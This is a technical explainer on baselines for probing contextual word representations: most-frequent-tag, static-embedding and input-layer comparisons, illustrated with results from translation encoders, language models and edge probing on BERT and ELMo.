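# Lexical, static-embedding and input-layer baselines for probing contextual word representations

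## What a probe measures and why the word alone can explain its score

A language model turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes a new version of that vector at every layer. The numbers come without labels, so researchers train a probe to find out what information they hold. A probe is a classifier, much smaller than the model, that takes the model's vectors as input and predicts a property that people have annotated, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Probing is one of the main methods for studying what language models learn about grammar, but its results are easy to overinterpret because many grammatical properties depend largely on the word itself. For example, "the" is a determiner in any context. Researchers therefore compare a probe with a lexical baseline, which is a probe that receives only context-free vectors of the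 words.

A researcher takes a corpus in which people have marked the part of speech of every word, runs the sentences through the model and saves the vectors from one layer. The probe trains on most of those vectors, each paired with its tag, and the researcher scores it on the rest. The model stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) explains that this confines all the learning to a shallow classifier, so a good score must draw on something already in the vectors.

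*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing with two functions. The model f maps a text x to an output and produces intermediate vectors f_l(x) at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property z. The score depends on f, g and the data each was trained on. The earliest probes in Belinkov's historical account date from 2015 and took as input word vectors that did not depend on the sentence. Vectors of this kind later became a standard baseline.

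Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask what a high probe score shows: does the representation encode linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" The question applies to BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned from raw text without part-of-speech tags, mostly by filling in missing words. If a probe then predicts the tags from BERT's vectors with 97% accuracy, BERT may have learned the parts of speech from raw text, or the probe may have learned to assign the tags from its own training examples.

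Their experiment shows that the second possibility is real. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, matching the number of tags in their part-of-speech data, and kept that label wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recovering the word's identity from the vector and memorising its label. On vectors from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.8% on the random labels and 97.3% on the real tags. A linear probe, the simplest kind, reached 71.2% on the random labels and 97.2% on the real tags. So word identity can be recovered even from vectors that a model has computed from a whole sentence, and a probe with enough capacity can score highly by using it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes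 also identify the token with high accuracy in the earliest layers of newer models.

Lexical baselines address this doubt about where the probe's accuracy comes from, but they don't test whether the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers erased a property from a model's vectors and found that a high probe score beforehand did not always mean a large drop in the model's performance afterwards. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found no statistically significant relation between the scores of three kinds of syntax probe and how well models did on targeted tests of grammar. A probe score, even with a baseline, is therefore not enough to show that a model knows grammar.

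### Types, tokens and three kinds of vector

A word type is the dictionary string, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. "Love is blind" and "greed can blind love" together contain two tokens of the type "love".

A static embedding gives each word type one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. As *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) points out, the verb "run" and the noun "run" therefore share a vector. GloVe, word2vec and fastText are well-known collections of static vectors, computed from which words appear near each other in very large bodies of text.

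The term "context-free" is slightly misleading for static embeddings, because a static vector for "run" reflects thousands of sentences that use the word, some as a noun and some as a verb. The vector contains no information specific to the sentence that the probe has to label.

A contextual representation is a vector for one token, which a model computes from the surrounding text. BERT uses the words on both sides. A causal model, the kind that generates text from left to right, uses only the word itself and what precedes it. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) has to account for this when separating the effect of the word from the effect of its context. At the start of "love is blind", for example, a causal model computes the vector for "love" from that word alone, so a probe on that vector is close to a word-only probe even at the deepest layer.

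Layer zero is the model's own input embedding, before any information passes between tokens. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a study of brain recordings, uses layer zero of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, because a vector at that level depends only on the word's identity. The study notes a complication with rarer words, which models split into pieces. Llama's vocabulary, for example, breaks "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew". The study takes the vector of the last piece, so at layer zero "corkscrew" is represented only by "crew". At higher layers, that vector also includes information from the earlier pieces, so part of an apparent gain from context can come from the model combining the pieces of a word. Averaging the vectors of the pieces, as some probing studies do, reduces the problem but does not fully remove it.

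### Three tasks, and the words a word-only probe receives

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each token its word class, such as noun for "love" in "love is blind" and verb for "love" in "they love opera". Dependency labelling names the grammatical relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on, such as subject or object. Semantic role labelling identifies the part a phrase plays in the event a verb describes. In "Mary pushed John", Mary does the pushing and John is pushed.

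A word-only probe for part of speech receives each word without its neighbours, so its best prediction for "love" is the class that "love" usually has.

For dependency labels, a word-only probe receives two words, because the researcher supplies each word together with its correct head. Given "the" with "dog" as its head, the label is almost certainly "determiner", whatever the rest of the sentence. In other cases the two words don't determine the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples "love is blind", where "love" is the subject, and "greed can blind love", where it is the direct object. Under Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme the paper uses, the head of "love" is "blind" in both sentences. A word-only probe therefore receives the same input for both and must get at least one of the two labels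 wrong.

For semantic roles, the probe receives the verb and a whole phrase. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts this and several other tasks into a common format called edge probing, in which the classifier receives only a combination of the vectors inside each given span. One of its examples pairs "eat" with "strawberry ice cream". These two spans are nearly enough to determine the role, because ice cream cannot be the eater. "Pushed" and "Mary" are not enough, because Mary is pushed in "John pushed Mary" but does the pushing in "Mary pushed John".

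A low word-only score therefore means something different in these two tasks than in tagging. It shows that the two words do not determine the label, even when the link between them is given.

### Baselines from weakest to strongest

The weakest comparison is the global majority baseline, which gives every token the most common label in the data, regardless of the word. If the most common label is noun and 30% of tokens are nouns, the baseline scores 30%. It controls only for uneven label frequencies.

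The most-frequent-tag baseline gives each word the label it most often had in the training data, which requires only counting. *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011), a textbook chapter, traces its use as a baseline to 1993 work by Charniak and colleagues, in which this "dumb" tagger got 90% of English tags right. In *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report that it is about 92% accurate on *Wall Street Journal* articles, where people and the best taggers both reach about 97%. They advise always comparing a classifier with a baseline at least this good.

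A table of counts has no entry for a word that never occurred in training, so the researcher must add a rule for such words. One option is to predict the most frequent tag in the training data. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, instead treat all words outside the vocabulary as a single unknown word and predict its most frequent tag. A table of counts also works poorly for tasks that involve two words, because most pairs of a word and its head are rare and their counts would often be missing.

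One-hot word identity gives each word type its own slot in a long vector, with a 1 in that slot and zeros elsewhere. The researcher trains a probe on these vectors as on any others. Pimentel and colleagues use a similar method, giving each type a random vector that training then adjusts. For a single word, the probe has the same information as the table of counts, and it should give much the same answers for words it has seen often. Unlike the table, this baseline uses the same kind of classifier as the contextual vectors, so the probe can combine what it has learned separately about two words. The baseline controls for the probe's ability to memorise, but it still provides no information about unseen words.

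Static embeddings give similar vectors to words that are used in similar ways, so a probe that has learned which region the nouns occupy can recognize a noun that wasn't in its training data. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) took 21,882 word forms that each have only one possible part of speech in a dictionary, and trained a small classifier to predict it from the form's vector. With word2vec vectors, the accuracy was 95%. Each form appears only once in the data, so memorizing the labels of other forms helps only if the vectors group words by class. The study left out ambiguous words, so the figure doesn't predict accuracy on running text, but it clearly shows that a static embedding holds much more than a word's identity. Some static embeddings also use spelling. For example, fastText builds its vectors partly from fragments of the word, so a probe can use an ending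 such as "-ly" as evidence.

Layer zero is usually the strictest of the five baselines because it shares the probed model's vocabulary, tokenization and training text. GloVe may differ from BERT in all three, and any of these differences could explain a gap between a GloVe probe and a BERT probe. With layer zero as the baseline, the gap reflects what the later layers add, which is what researchers usually want to measure. For the same reason, Tenney and colleagues compare each model with the most closely related vectors that do not depend on context. This ranking is a rule of thumb, since a static embedding trained on a huge corpus may outscore the input layer of a small model, and the "corkscrew" problem can lower layer zero's score.

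### Scoring the difference

Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens and the baseline predicts each word's most frequent tag, or the global majority tag for unseen words.

| Kind of word | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only one possible tag | 700 | 700 |
| Ambiguous, with the usual tag right 80% of the time | 250 | 200 |
| Not in the training data | 50 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 915 |

The word-only score is 91.5%. Now a probe on contextual vectors gets 965 tokens right, or 96.5%. There are two common ways of expressing the improvement:

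- Gain over baseline is the probe's score minus the baseline's score: 96.5 − 91.5 = 5 points.
- Relative error reduction is the gain divided by the errors that the baseline leaves: 5 / (100 − 91.5) = 59%.

The five-point gain and the 59% error reduction describe the same 50 tokens, but 59% sounds more impressive, and authors can pick whichever figure suits their argument. The gain measures how much of the total score needs more than the baseline. Error reduction is fairer when comparing tasks, because a baseline at 91.5% leaves room for a gain of at most 8.5 points, while a baseline at 60% leaves room for 40. Tenney and colleagues report a case very like the invented one. For part of speech, ELMo improves on its own layer zero by 6.3 points, which they call small, and they add that this removes 66% of the errors.

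The 59% figure may understate the result. If human annotators agree on only 97% of tags, as Jurafsky and Martin report for English, then some of the probe's remaining "errors" are disagreements about the right tag, and the probe has gained 5 of the 5.5 points it could realistically gain.

Real text is harder than the example in that most of its tokens are ambiguous, meaning the word can take more than one tag. Jurafsky and Martin count tags in two standard English corpora and find that only 14–15% of word types are ambiguous, but these include common words such as "that", "back" and "down", and make up 55–67% of tokens. "Back" alone can have six different tags. For the baseline to reach 92% on the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, where 55% of tokens are ambiguous, the usual tag must be right for roughly 85% of those tokens (leaving unseen words aside). The word-only score is therefore high because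 ambiguous words take their usual tag most of the time.

Neither measure shows which of the baseline's errors the probe corrects. The baseline in the example makes 85 errors, 50 on ambiguous words and 35 on unseen ones. If the probe's 50 extra correct answers are all on ambiguous words, it must be using the sentence. But they could equally be on all 35 unseen words and only 15 ambiguous ones, and spelling alone is enough to tag many unseen words. Suppose a static embedding with access to spelling gets 25 of those 35 right. The word-only score rises to 94%, so the probe's gain falls from 5 points to 2.5 and the error reduction from 59% to 42%, even though the model is the same. A gain therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline, and a gain over the most frequent tag is at best an upper estimate of what the sentence contributed.

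Subtracting the baseline score can also understate what context added. Deeper layers may make some of the word's identity harder to recover, so the contextual probe loses points that the baseline probe keeps. Conditional probing addresses this by giving the probe both the baseline vector and the contextual one.

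## Most-frequent-tag baselines for translation and language-model encoders

Before BERT, researchers often probed translation systems to find out what a model learns about grammar. In a neural translation system, an encoder computes a vector for every source word at every layer, and a decoder produces the translation from those vectors. The encoders' first results looked good, but the part-of-speech baseline was so weak that almost any vector would have beaten it. Two studies, from 2017 and 2018, used the most-frequent-tag baseline instead and got quite different results.

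### Translation encoders on part-of-speech and semantic tags

In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2017) trained systems to translate English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, using two million sentences from United Nations documents. Each encoder was a four-layer LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, and in the main experiments it read only from left to right. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict each English word's tag from the encoder's 500-number vector for that word.

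The part-of-speech data was *Wall Street Journal* text with 34 tags. The second task was semantic tagging, which was new at the time and had 66 tags. Bjerva, Plank and Bos (2016), in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks*, had designed it to mark differences in meaning that part-of-speech tags miss. For example, "every", "no" and "some" are all determiners but have three different semantic tags. The word alone often determines the tag, as in these cases, but some tags depend on the rest of the sentence. "Herself" is reflexive in "Sarah bought herself a book" and emphatic in "Sarah herself bought a book".

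The researchers used two word-only baselines besides layer zero. The most-frequent-tag baseline gave unseen words the most common tag overall. The other was a probe on skip-gram vectors, a kind of static embedding, trained on the English half of the same United Nations text. The researchers also trained a translation-style network directly on the tags to see how well such a network could do. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the encoder's scores averaged over the five target languages.

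| Input | Part of speech | Semantic tags |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 91.95 | 82.00 |
| Skip-gram vectors | 87.06 | 81.11 |
| Layer zero | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Layer 1 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Layer 2 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Layer 3 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| Layer 4 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Network trained on the tags | 95.55 | 91.41 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the encoder's best layer beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by only 0.05 points. The same layer beat the encoder's layer zero by 4.1 points and made 34% fewer errors. Both baselines are word-only, but a researcher who had run only the second comparison would have reported a clear effect of context.

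The semantic tags don't have this problem, because the word-only scores are nearly equal. Layer 4 scores 6.2 points above the most-frequent-tag baseline and 6.4 above layer zero, so including the preceding words in the vector removes about a third of the errors.

The probe improved most on discourse relations, such as whether "and" joins two words or two clauses, when it used layer 4 instead of layer 1. It did worse on words that express necessity, possibility or negation, such as "must", "might" and "not". Belinkov and colleagues suggest that these words are so few and so rarely ambiguous that the probe can memorise them, which is easier from a lower layer.

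One reason to treat the size of the semantic gain with caution is that the baseline differs between studies. On almost the same data, and with the same rule for unseen words, Bjerva and colleagues got 84.6% from the most frequent tag rather than 82.0%, possibly because the two groups split the text into words differently. With the higher figure, the gain at layer 4 would be 3.6 points.

The second is that a rule-based program produced most of the tags. Bjerva and colleagues also tested their taggers on 1,718 tokens with hand-corrected tags. The baseline fell from 84.6% to 77.4% and their best tagger from 95.1% to 83.6%, so the advantage of seeing the sentence shrank from 10.5 points to about 6. Some of the gain on automatic tags may therefore come from learning patterns specific to the program's tagging, although the corrected sample is small and comes from a different corpus.

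The part-of-speech result depended on the encoder. When Belinkov and colleagues used encoders that read the sentence in both directions, layer 1 reached 93.3%, 1.4 points above the most-frequent-tag baseline. The best semantic score rose to 91.9%, almost 10 points above its baseline. A follow-up study, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), found a much wider gap for English parts of speech, 95.8% against a baseline of 90.1%. Its encoders built word representations from characters and read in both directions, and its probe received all four layers at once, so it's hard to tell which change mattered most.

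The follow-up also used a count-based baseline for dependency labels. It gives each pair of a word and its head the pair's most frequent label in training, or the word's most frequent label if the pair never occurred there. For English, the baseline scored 67.1%, against 93.4% for the probe. The 26-point gap overstates what context adds, because some of it comes from pairs missing from the table of counts. The baseline scored lowest for Russian, at 59.4%, where the researchers had less than a third as many tagged sentences as for English.

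### The weaker baseline in earlier studies

Earlier studies had reported that translation encoders beat a majority baseline on part of speech. Belinkov and colleagues point out that this was only the global majority baseline. They name two such studies, one of which was their own: Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*

Labelling every word a singular noun is an easy baseline to beat. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) probed five encoders for 45 part-of-speech tags, and all five beat it. Two of the encoders had learned only to reproduce their input, not to translate it, and for one of these the input was English with the words in scrambled order. Because a word's most frequent tag is so often correct, a probe can easily beat this baseline using any vector from which it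 can recover the word.

Besides the majority baseline, Shi and colleagues used the two copying encoders as a lower bound, which the translation encoders beat by a wide margin. The global majority is a reasonable baseline for some of their other tasks. Whether a sentence is active or passive, for example, is a property of the whole sentence, so there is no single word to look up. Always answering "active" was right 82.8% of the time, while a probe on a translation encoder was right 92.8% of the time and a probe on a copying encoder 82.7%.

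### Language models and CCG supertags

Zhang and Bowman asked whether a model's training task affects how much syntax it learns. They trained LSTMs of similar design on news text to predict the next word, translate into German, predict the next sentence (skip-thought), or reproduce the input. For the bidirectional language model, they used one network that read forwards and another that read backwards, and concatenated their vectors. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either parts of speech or CCG supertags.

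In combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), a word's supertag records what the word combines with and what the combination produces. X/Y means the word takes a Y on its right and produces an X, while X\Y means it takes the Y on its left. "The" is NP/N because it takes a noun (N) and produces a noun phrase (NP). In "she runs the office", the supertag of "runs" is (S\NP)/NP because the verb takes a noun phrase on its right, then another on its left, and produces a sentence (S). In "she runs", the supertag is S\NP. "Runs" has the same part of speech in both sentences, but its supertag depends on what follows it.

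The data contains 1,327 supertags, compared with 45 parts of speech. Once every word has its supertag, only a few parses of the sentence remain possible, so Zhang and Bowman describe supertagging as almost parsing.

Word identity predicts parts of speech much better than supertags. The most-frequent-tag baseline scored 89.9% on parts of speech and 71.6% on supertags. The best bidirectional language models reached 97.0% and 93.1%, gains of 7.1 and 21.5 points. The relative error reductions are much closer, at 70% and 76%, so the larger gain on supertags comes mostly from the larger number of errors the baseline makes.

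A comparison with forward-only language models gives more direct evidence that predicting supertags requires sentence context. A model that reads only from left to right lost about 2 points on part-of-speech tagging and 8 on supertagging. This may be because, as in the "runs" example, a forward model computes the verb's vector before it reaches any object.

Language-model encoders also captured more syntax than translation encoders. A bidirectional language model trained on one million sentences scored 96.4% and 92.5%, slightly ahead of the best translation encoder, which scored 96.0% and 92.2% after training on five million. That translation encoder still beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by 6.1 points on part-of-speech tagging, whereas the left-to-right encoders of Belinkov and colleagues had only matched the baseline.

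Probes did far worse on some contextual vectors than on the word alone. One skip-thought encoder is an extreme example of how much word information a deeper layer can lose. A part-of-speech probe scored 89.9% using layer zero and 44.3% using the second layer, about 46 points below the layer-zero baseline.

### Memorising tags with many labels and with few

Zhang and Bowman included an untrained, randomly initialised model. At layer zero, each word has a random vector that encodes no information about grammar or meaning. Yet a probe on these vectors scored 90.2% on parts of speech and 71.6% on supertags, almost exactly the same as the most-frequent-tag baseline.

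The scores match because a word-only probe can at best give each word its usual tag. Let p(w) be the share of tokens that are the word w, and p(t | w) the share of those that have the tag t. The best accuracy that any word-only method can reach is then

Σ_w p(w) · max_t p(t | w)

Zhang and Bowman describe the most-frequent-tag score as an upper bound for layer zero. Random vectors are enough to reach this bound, as one-hot vectors would be, because the probe only has to distinguish words.

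With all the tagged data, training the vectors made no significant difference. But the bound assumes there is enough tagged data to establish each word's usual tag. Zhang and Bowman repeated the experiment with 10% and then 1% (about 400) of the tagged sentences. Many of the words in the test set would then be missing from the probe's training data. In the table, the trained model is the bidirectional language model with the most training text, 63 million sentences. The upper-layer scores are for the better of its two layers and, in the untrained encoder, for the first layer.

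| Input | Part of speech: all labels | 10% | 1% | Supertags: all labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Layer zero, untrained | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Layer zero, trained | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Upper layer, untrained | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Upper layer, trained | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

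When the probe is trained on only about 400 tagged sentences, its part-of-speech accuracy falls to 79.1% with untrained vectors, slightly below the most-frequent-tag baseline. With trained vectors, accuracy drops by less than a point, to 89.7%, which is nearly as good as a most-frequent-tag baseline built from a hundred times as many sentences.

The probe can't have memorised tags for words it never saw, so it probably relies on the similar vectors that training gives to words with similar uses. This similarity adds little when there are plenty of labels, because the probe can learn each common word's class directly from the tags.

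The most-frequent-tag baseline measures what someone could learn about each word from the tagged data alone. The trained layer-zero baseline also includes what the model learned about the word from raw text.

The choice of baseline matters more when there is less tagged data. With all the labels, the language model's gain on parts of speech is 7.0 points over the most frequent tag and 6.3 over its own layer zero. With 1% of the labels, the first gain nearly doubles to 13.0 points and the second falls to 5.1. The language model is the same in both cases, but the most-frequent-tag baseline is worse with fewer labels to count.

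The choice of baseline can determine whether there is a gain. With 1% of the labels, the first layer of one skip-thought encoder scored 83.4% on part-of-speech tagging, 1.6 points above the most-frequent-tag baseline but 1.4 points below the encoder's layer zero.

This matters most for small corpora, where tables of counts are least reliable. The type of text matters too. The most-frequent-tag baseline of Bjerva and colleagues scored 85.1% on the English part of the Universal Dependencies data, with about 205,000 training tokens and only 17 tags. Zhang and Bowman's baseline scored 88.6% on newspaper text with 10% of their labels, even though it had more than twice as many tags to choose from and less than half as much tagged text. Static embeddings such as fastText avoid much of the problem.

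### Why layer zero falls below the most frequent tag in one study and not in the other

In the translation study, layer zero scored about 4 points below the most-frequent-tag baseline on part-of-speech tagging. In Zhang and Bowman's study, it matched or slightly exceeded the baseline. Both studies used the standard split of the same newspaper corpus and all the training labels. The table below compares encoders of the same general kind, bidirectional translation models.

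| Part-of-speech accuracy | Belinkov and colleagues | Zhang and Bowman |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 91.95 | 89.9 |
| Layer zero | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Best contextual layer | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| Gain over most frequent tag | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Gain over layer zero | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Unknown words are the most likely cause, although neither group tested this directly. Zhang and Bowman's table of counts treats every word outside their models' 50,000-word vocabulary as the same unknown word, so the table and layer zero had the same information about every token. Zhang and Bowman acknowledge that the baseline's text differs slightly in genre from the models' training text, but both are news.

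Belinkov and colleagues describe no such restriction. The words in their table came from the tagged newspaper text, while layer zero's vocabulary came from United Nations documents. If an American company's name is common in the *Wall Street Journal* but absent from the United Nations documents, the table contains its usual tag, but the encoder has only a shared vector for unknown words.

Several results fit this explanation. The skip-gram vectors, which came from the same United Nations text, also fell well below the table. Layer zero nearly matched the table on semantic tags, where the example sentences are about presidents, elections and troops. These subjects are closer to those of United Nations documents than company news is. The morphology study by Belinkov and colleagues shows how much unknown words can lower scores. In Arabic, encoders that built words from characters beat encoders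 with a fixed list of words by 14.3 points on part of speech overall, and by 37.6 points on words that had not appeared in training.

The probes may also have contributed. Belinkov and colleagues used a hidden layer half as wide and trained it with dropout, which randomly switched off half its units at each step. Dropout discourages a network from relying on a few units and could make it harder for the probe to memorise a separate tag for each of thousands of words. This too is an inference, since no experiment varied the probe while keeping the vectors fixed.

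In Zhang and Bowman's results, layer zero exceeds its upper bound, the accuracy of the most frequent tag. Their untrained vectors scored 0.3 points above it, and the vectors of their largest language model scored 0.7 above. This is possible because the bound is exact only if the word and tag frequencies are the same in the training and test data, which they never quite are. Some words in the models' vocabulary may also be missing from the tagged text, and a probe's predictions for them can be better or worse than the table's. For the trained vectors, similarity to known words probably helps as well.

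The two studies report different gains over the most-frequent-tag baseline but similar gains over layer zero, where context adds 5.4 points in one and 5.8 in the other. This is probably because an unknown word lowers the score both at layer zero and at the layers above it, so much of the loss cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The most-frequent-tag baseline uses a table of counts that doesn't share the encoder's vocabulary, so the loss doesn't cancel. The similar gains over layer zero could still be partly a coincidence, because the encoders also differed in depth, training text and target language.

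## Edge probing and its lexical baselines

Most of the probes on translation and language-model encoders labelled one word at a time, but many linguistic labels apply to a phrase or to the relation between two phrases. Edge probing, which Tenney and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles all three with one kind of classifier. They also trained a word-only version for every task and encoder, so their results can be used to examine how much each kind of label depends on the sentence beyond the words being labelled.

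### How an edge probe works

Each example consists of a sentence, one or two spans of consecutive words, and a label. Part-of-speech tagging uses a single one-word span. Semantic role labelling uses two spans, one for the verb and one for an argument (a phrase that fills one of the verb's roles).

The spans come from human annotation. The probe only has to choose the label, so its scores aren't comparable with those of a full parser, which also has to find the spans. The probe works in four steps:

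1. The frozen encoder computes a vector for every token in the sentence.
2. A linear layer reduces each vector to 256 numbers. If there are two spans, each has its own linear layer, so the probe can extract different information from a verb and from its argument.
3. The probe combines the vectors inside each span into one. It learns how much weight to give each token and adds up the weighted vectors. Tokens outside the span play no part.
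4. A classifier with two layers takes the span vectors and outputs a separate probability for each label.

The lexical baseline ignores the order of words inside a span, because a weighted sum of context-free vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". On tasks with long spans, the gain over the baseline therefore includes whatever the encoder computes from that order. This matters for constituent labelling, where the probe has to name the type of a whole phrase such as "is a global brand", but not for part-of-speech tagging, where each span is a single word.

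Since every label has its own probability, the probe can assign several labels to one example, or none. Tenney and colleagues score all the tasks with F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the probe assigned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 examples have one correct label each, and the probe assigns 90 labels, 81 of them correct. Precision is 90%, recall is 81% and F1 is 85.3%. If the probe always assigned exactly one label to each example, F1 would equal accuracy. The relative error reductions below treat 100 minus F1 as the error, which is good enough for comparing tasks, although it isn't strictly a count of wrong answers.

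### Baselines and scores for each encoder

Each encoder has its own lexical baseline:

| Encoder | Training task | Baseline vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Translating English into German | GloVe |
| ELMo | Predicting the next and the previous word | Output of its character network (layer zero) |
| GPT | Predicting the next word | Its embeddings of word pieces |
| BERT-base and BERT-large | Mostly filling in missing words | Their embeddings of word pieces |

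ELMo's character network computes a word's vector from its spelling, before the two LSTM layers add context. GPT here means OpenAI's original 2018 model. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24.

The full representation always includes the baseline vectors. CoVe's vectors are concatenated with GloVe's. For ELMo, the probe learns a weighted sum of all the layers, including layer zero. Deeper layers can lose a word's identity, but the probe can partly compensate by putting weight on layer zero.

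For GPT and BERT, Tenney and colleagues tried both a weighted sum of all layers and the top layer joined to the input embeddings. The choice makes a large difference. On constituents, BERT-large scores 87.0 with the weighted sum and 80.1 with the top layer, gains of 18.0 and 11.1 points over the same baseline. They attribute the difference to the middle layers, which seem to hold the most relevant information.

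The table below gives F1 scores for ELMo and BERT-large, both with the weighted sum. ELMo's gains are the published values, which were calculated from unrounded scores. The other gains and the error reductions were calculated from the figures in the table.

| Task | ELMo: baseline | Full | Gain | Error reduction | BERT-large: baseline | Full | Gain | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
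| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 | 77% |
| Entity types | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 | 57% |
| Semantic roles, all | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 | 62% | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 | 67% |
| Core roles | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 72% | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 | 77% |
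| Non-core roles | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 36% | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 | 43% |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 65% |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 | 30% |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 | 14% |
| Winograd coreference | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | −2% | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Relation classification | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |

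The ELMo probe scores higher than the word-only probe by about 6 points on part of speech, 14 on dependencies and 16 on semantic roles, but on all three tasks it eliminates roughly two-thirds of the word-only probe's errors. The point gains differ mainly because the word-only probe is already much more accurate on parts of speech than on semantic roles.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a related one-word task. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a probe for inflection, such as plural or past tense, scored 0.940 on the input layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.977 a quarter of the way up the network.

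### How the gain changes with the baseline

An encoder's own input layer is the natural baseline, but researchers often use GloVe for every model because it is easy to obtain. The published scores show how much this choice can matter. The table gives ELMo's full score minus each of four word-only scores.

| ELMo's gain over | Part of speech | Dependencies | Semantic roles | Proto-roles (SPR2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
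| Its own character network | 6.3 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| BERT-large's input embeddings | 8.6 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT's input embeddings | 8.5 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 0.9 |
| GloVe | 11.0 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 6.5 |

ELMo's contextual layers add 16.0 points on semantic roles over its character network, which scores 74.1. The gain almost doubles to 30.4 points when the baseline is GloVe, which scores 59.7, although ELMo is the same in both comparisons. These two word-only baselines differ by 14.4 points, nearly as much as the contextual layers add, even though none of the four baselines uses the sentence outside the spans.

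GloVe's vectors were trained on 840 billion tokens of web pages, so a shortage of text doesn't explain its weakness. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the character network and the word-piece embeddings handle word endings better. GloVe gives each word form a separate vector, which makes it harder for a probe to use the ending that "pushed" and "endorsed" share. If their suggestion is right, the gain over GloVe comes from information about spelling as well as information about the sentence.

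Error reductions also change with the baseline, though less. ELMo makes 77% fewer errors than GloVe on part-of-speech tagging, 76% fewer on dependencies and 75% fewer on semantic roles, so the reductions are even more similar across the three tasks than before.

To compare encoders, researchers need full scores rather than each encoder's gain over its own baseline, because the baselines differ. On semantic roles, CoVe gains 20.7 points and ELMo gains 16.0, but CoVe's full score is 80.4 and ELMo's is 90.1. CoVe gains more because its baseline, GloVe, scores lower than ELMo's. On part of speech, BERT-large gains 2.5 points more than ELMo, but almost all of that difference comes from BERT-large's lower baseline, since their full scores differ by only 0.2.

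### Whether context helps syntax more than semantics

Tenney and colleagues conclude that contextual vectors improve on their baselines mostly in syntactic tasks, "suggesting that these embeddings encode syntax more so than higher-level semantics". *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) still repeats this claim as background to a study of fiction.

For ELMo, relative error reduction mostly supports them. ELMo removes 50% to 69% of errors on parts of speech, constituents and dependencies, but at most 36% on coreference, proto-roles and non-core semantic roles. Relation classification is an exception at 50%, though much of that gain needs little understanding of the sentence.

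The comparison between core and non-core roles is the most informative, because both come from the same corpus and have nearly equal baselines. Core roles are the participants that a verb calls for, such as the one who pushes and the one who is pushed. Non-core roles include purpose, cause and negation. ELMo gains 19.0 points on core roles and 8.8 on non-core roles. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since the probe had 411,000 examples for 6 core labels and only 170,000 for 21 non-core labels.

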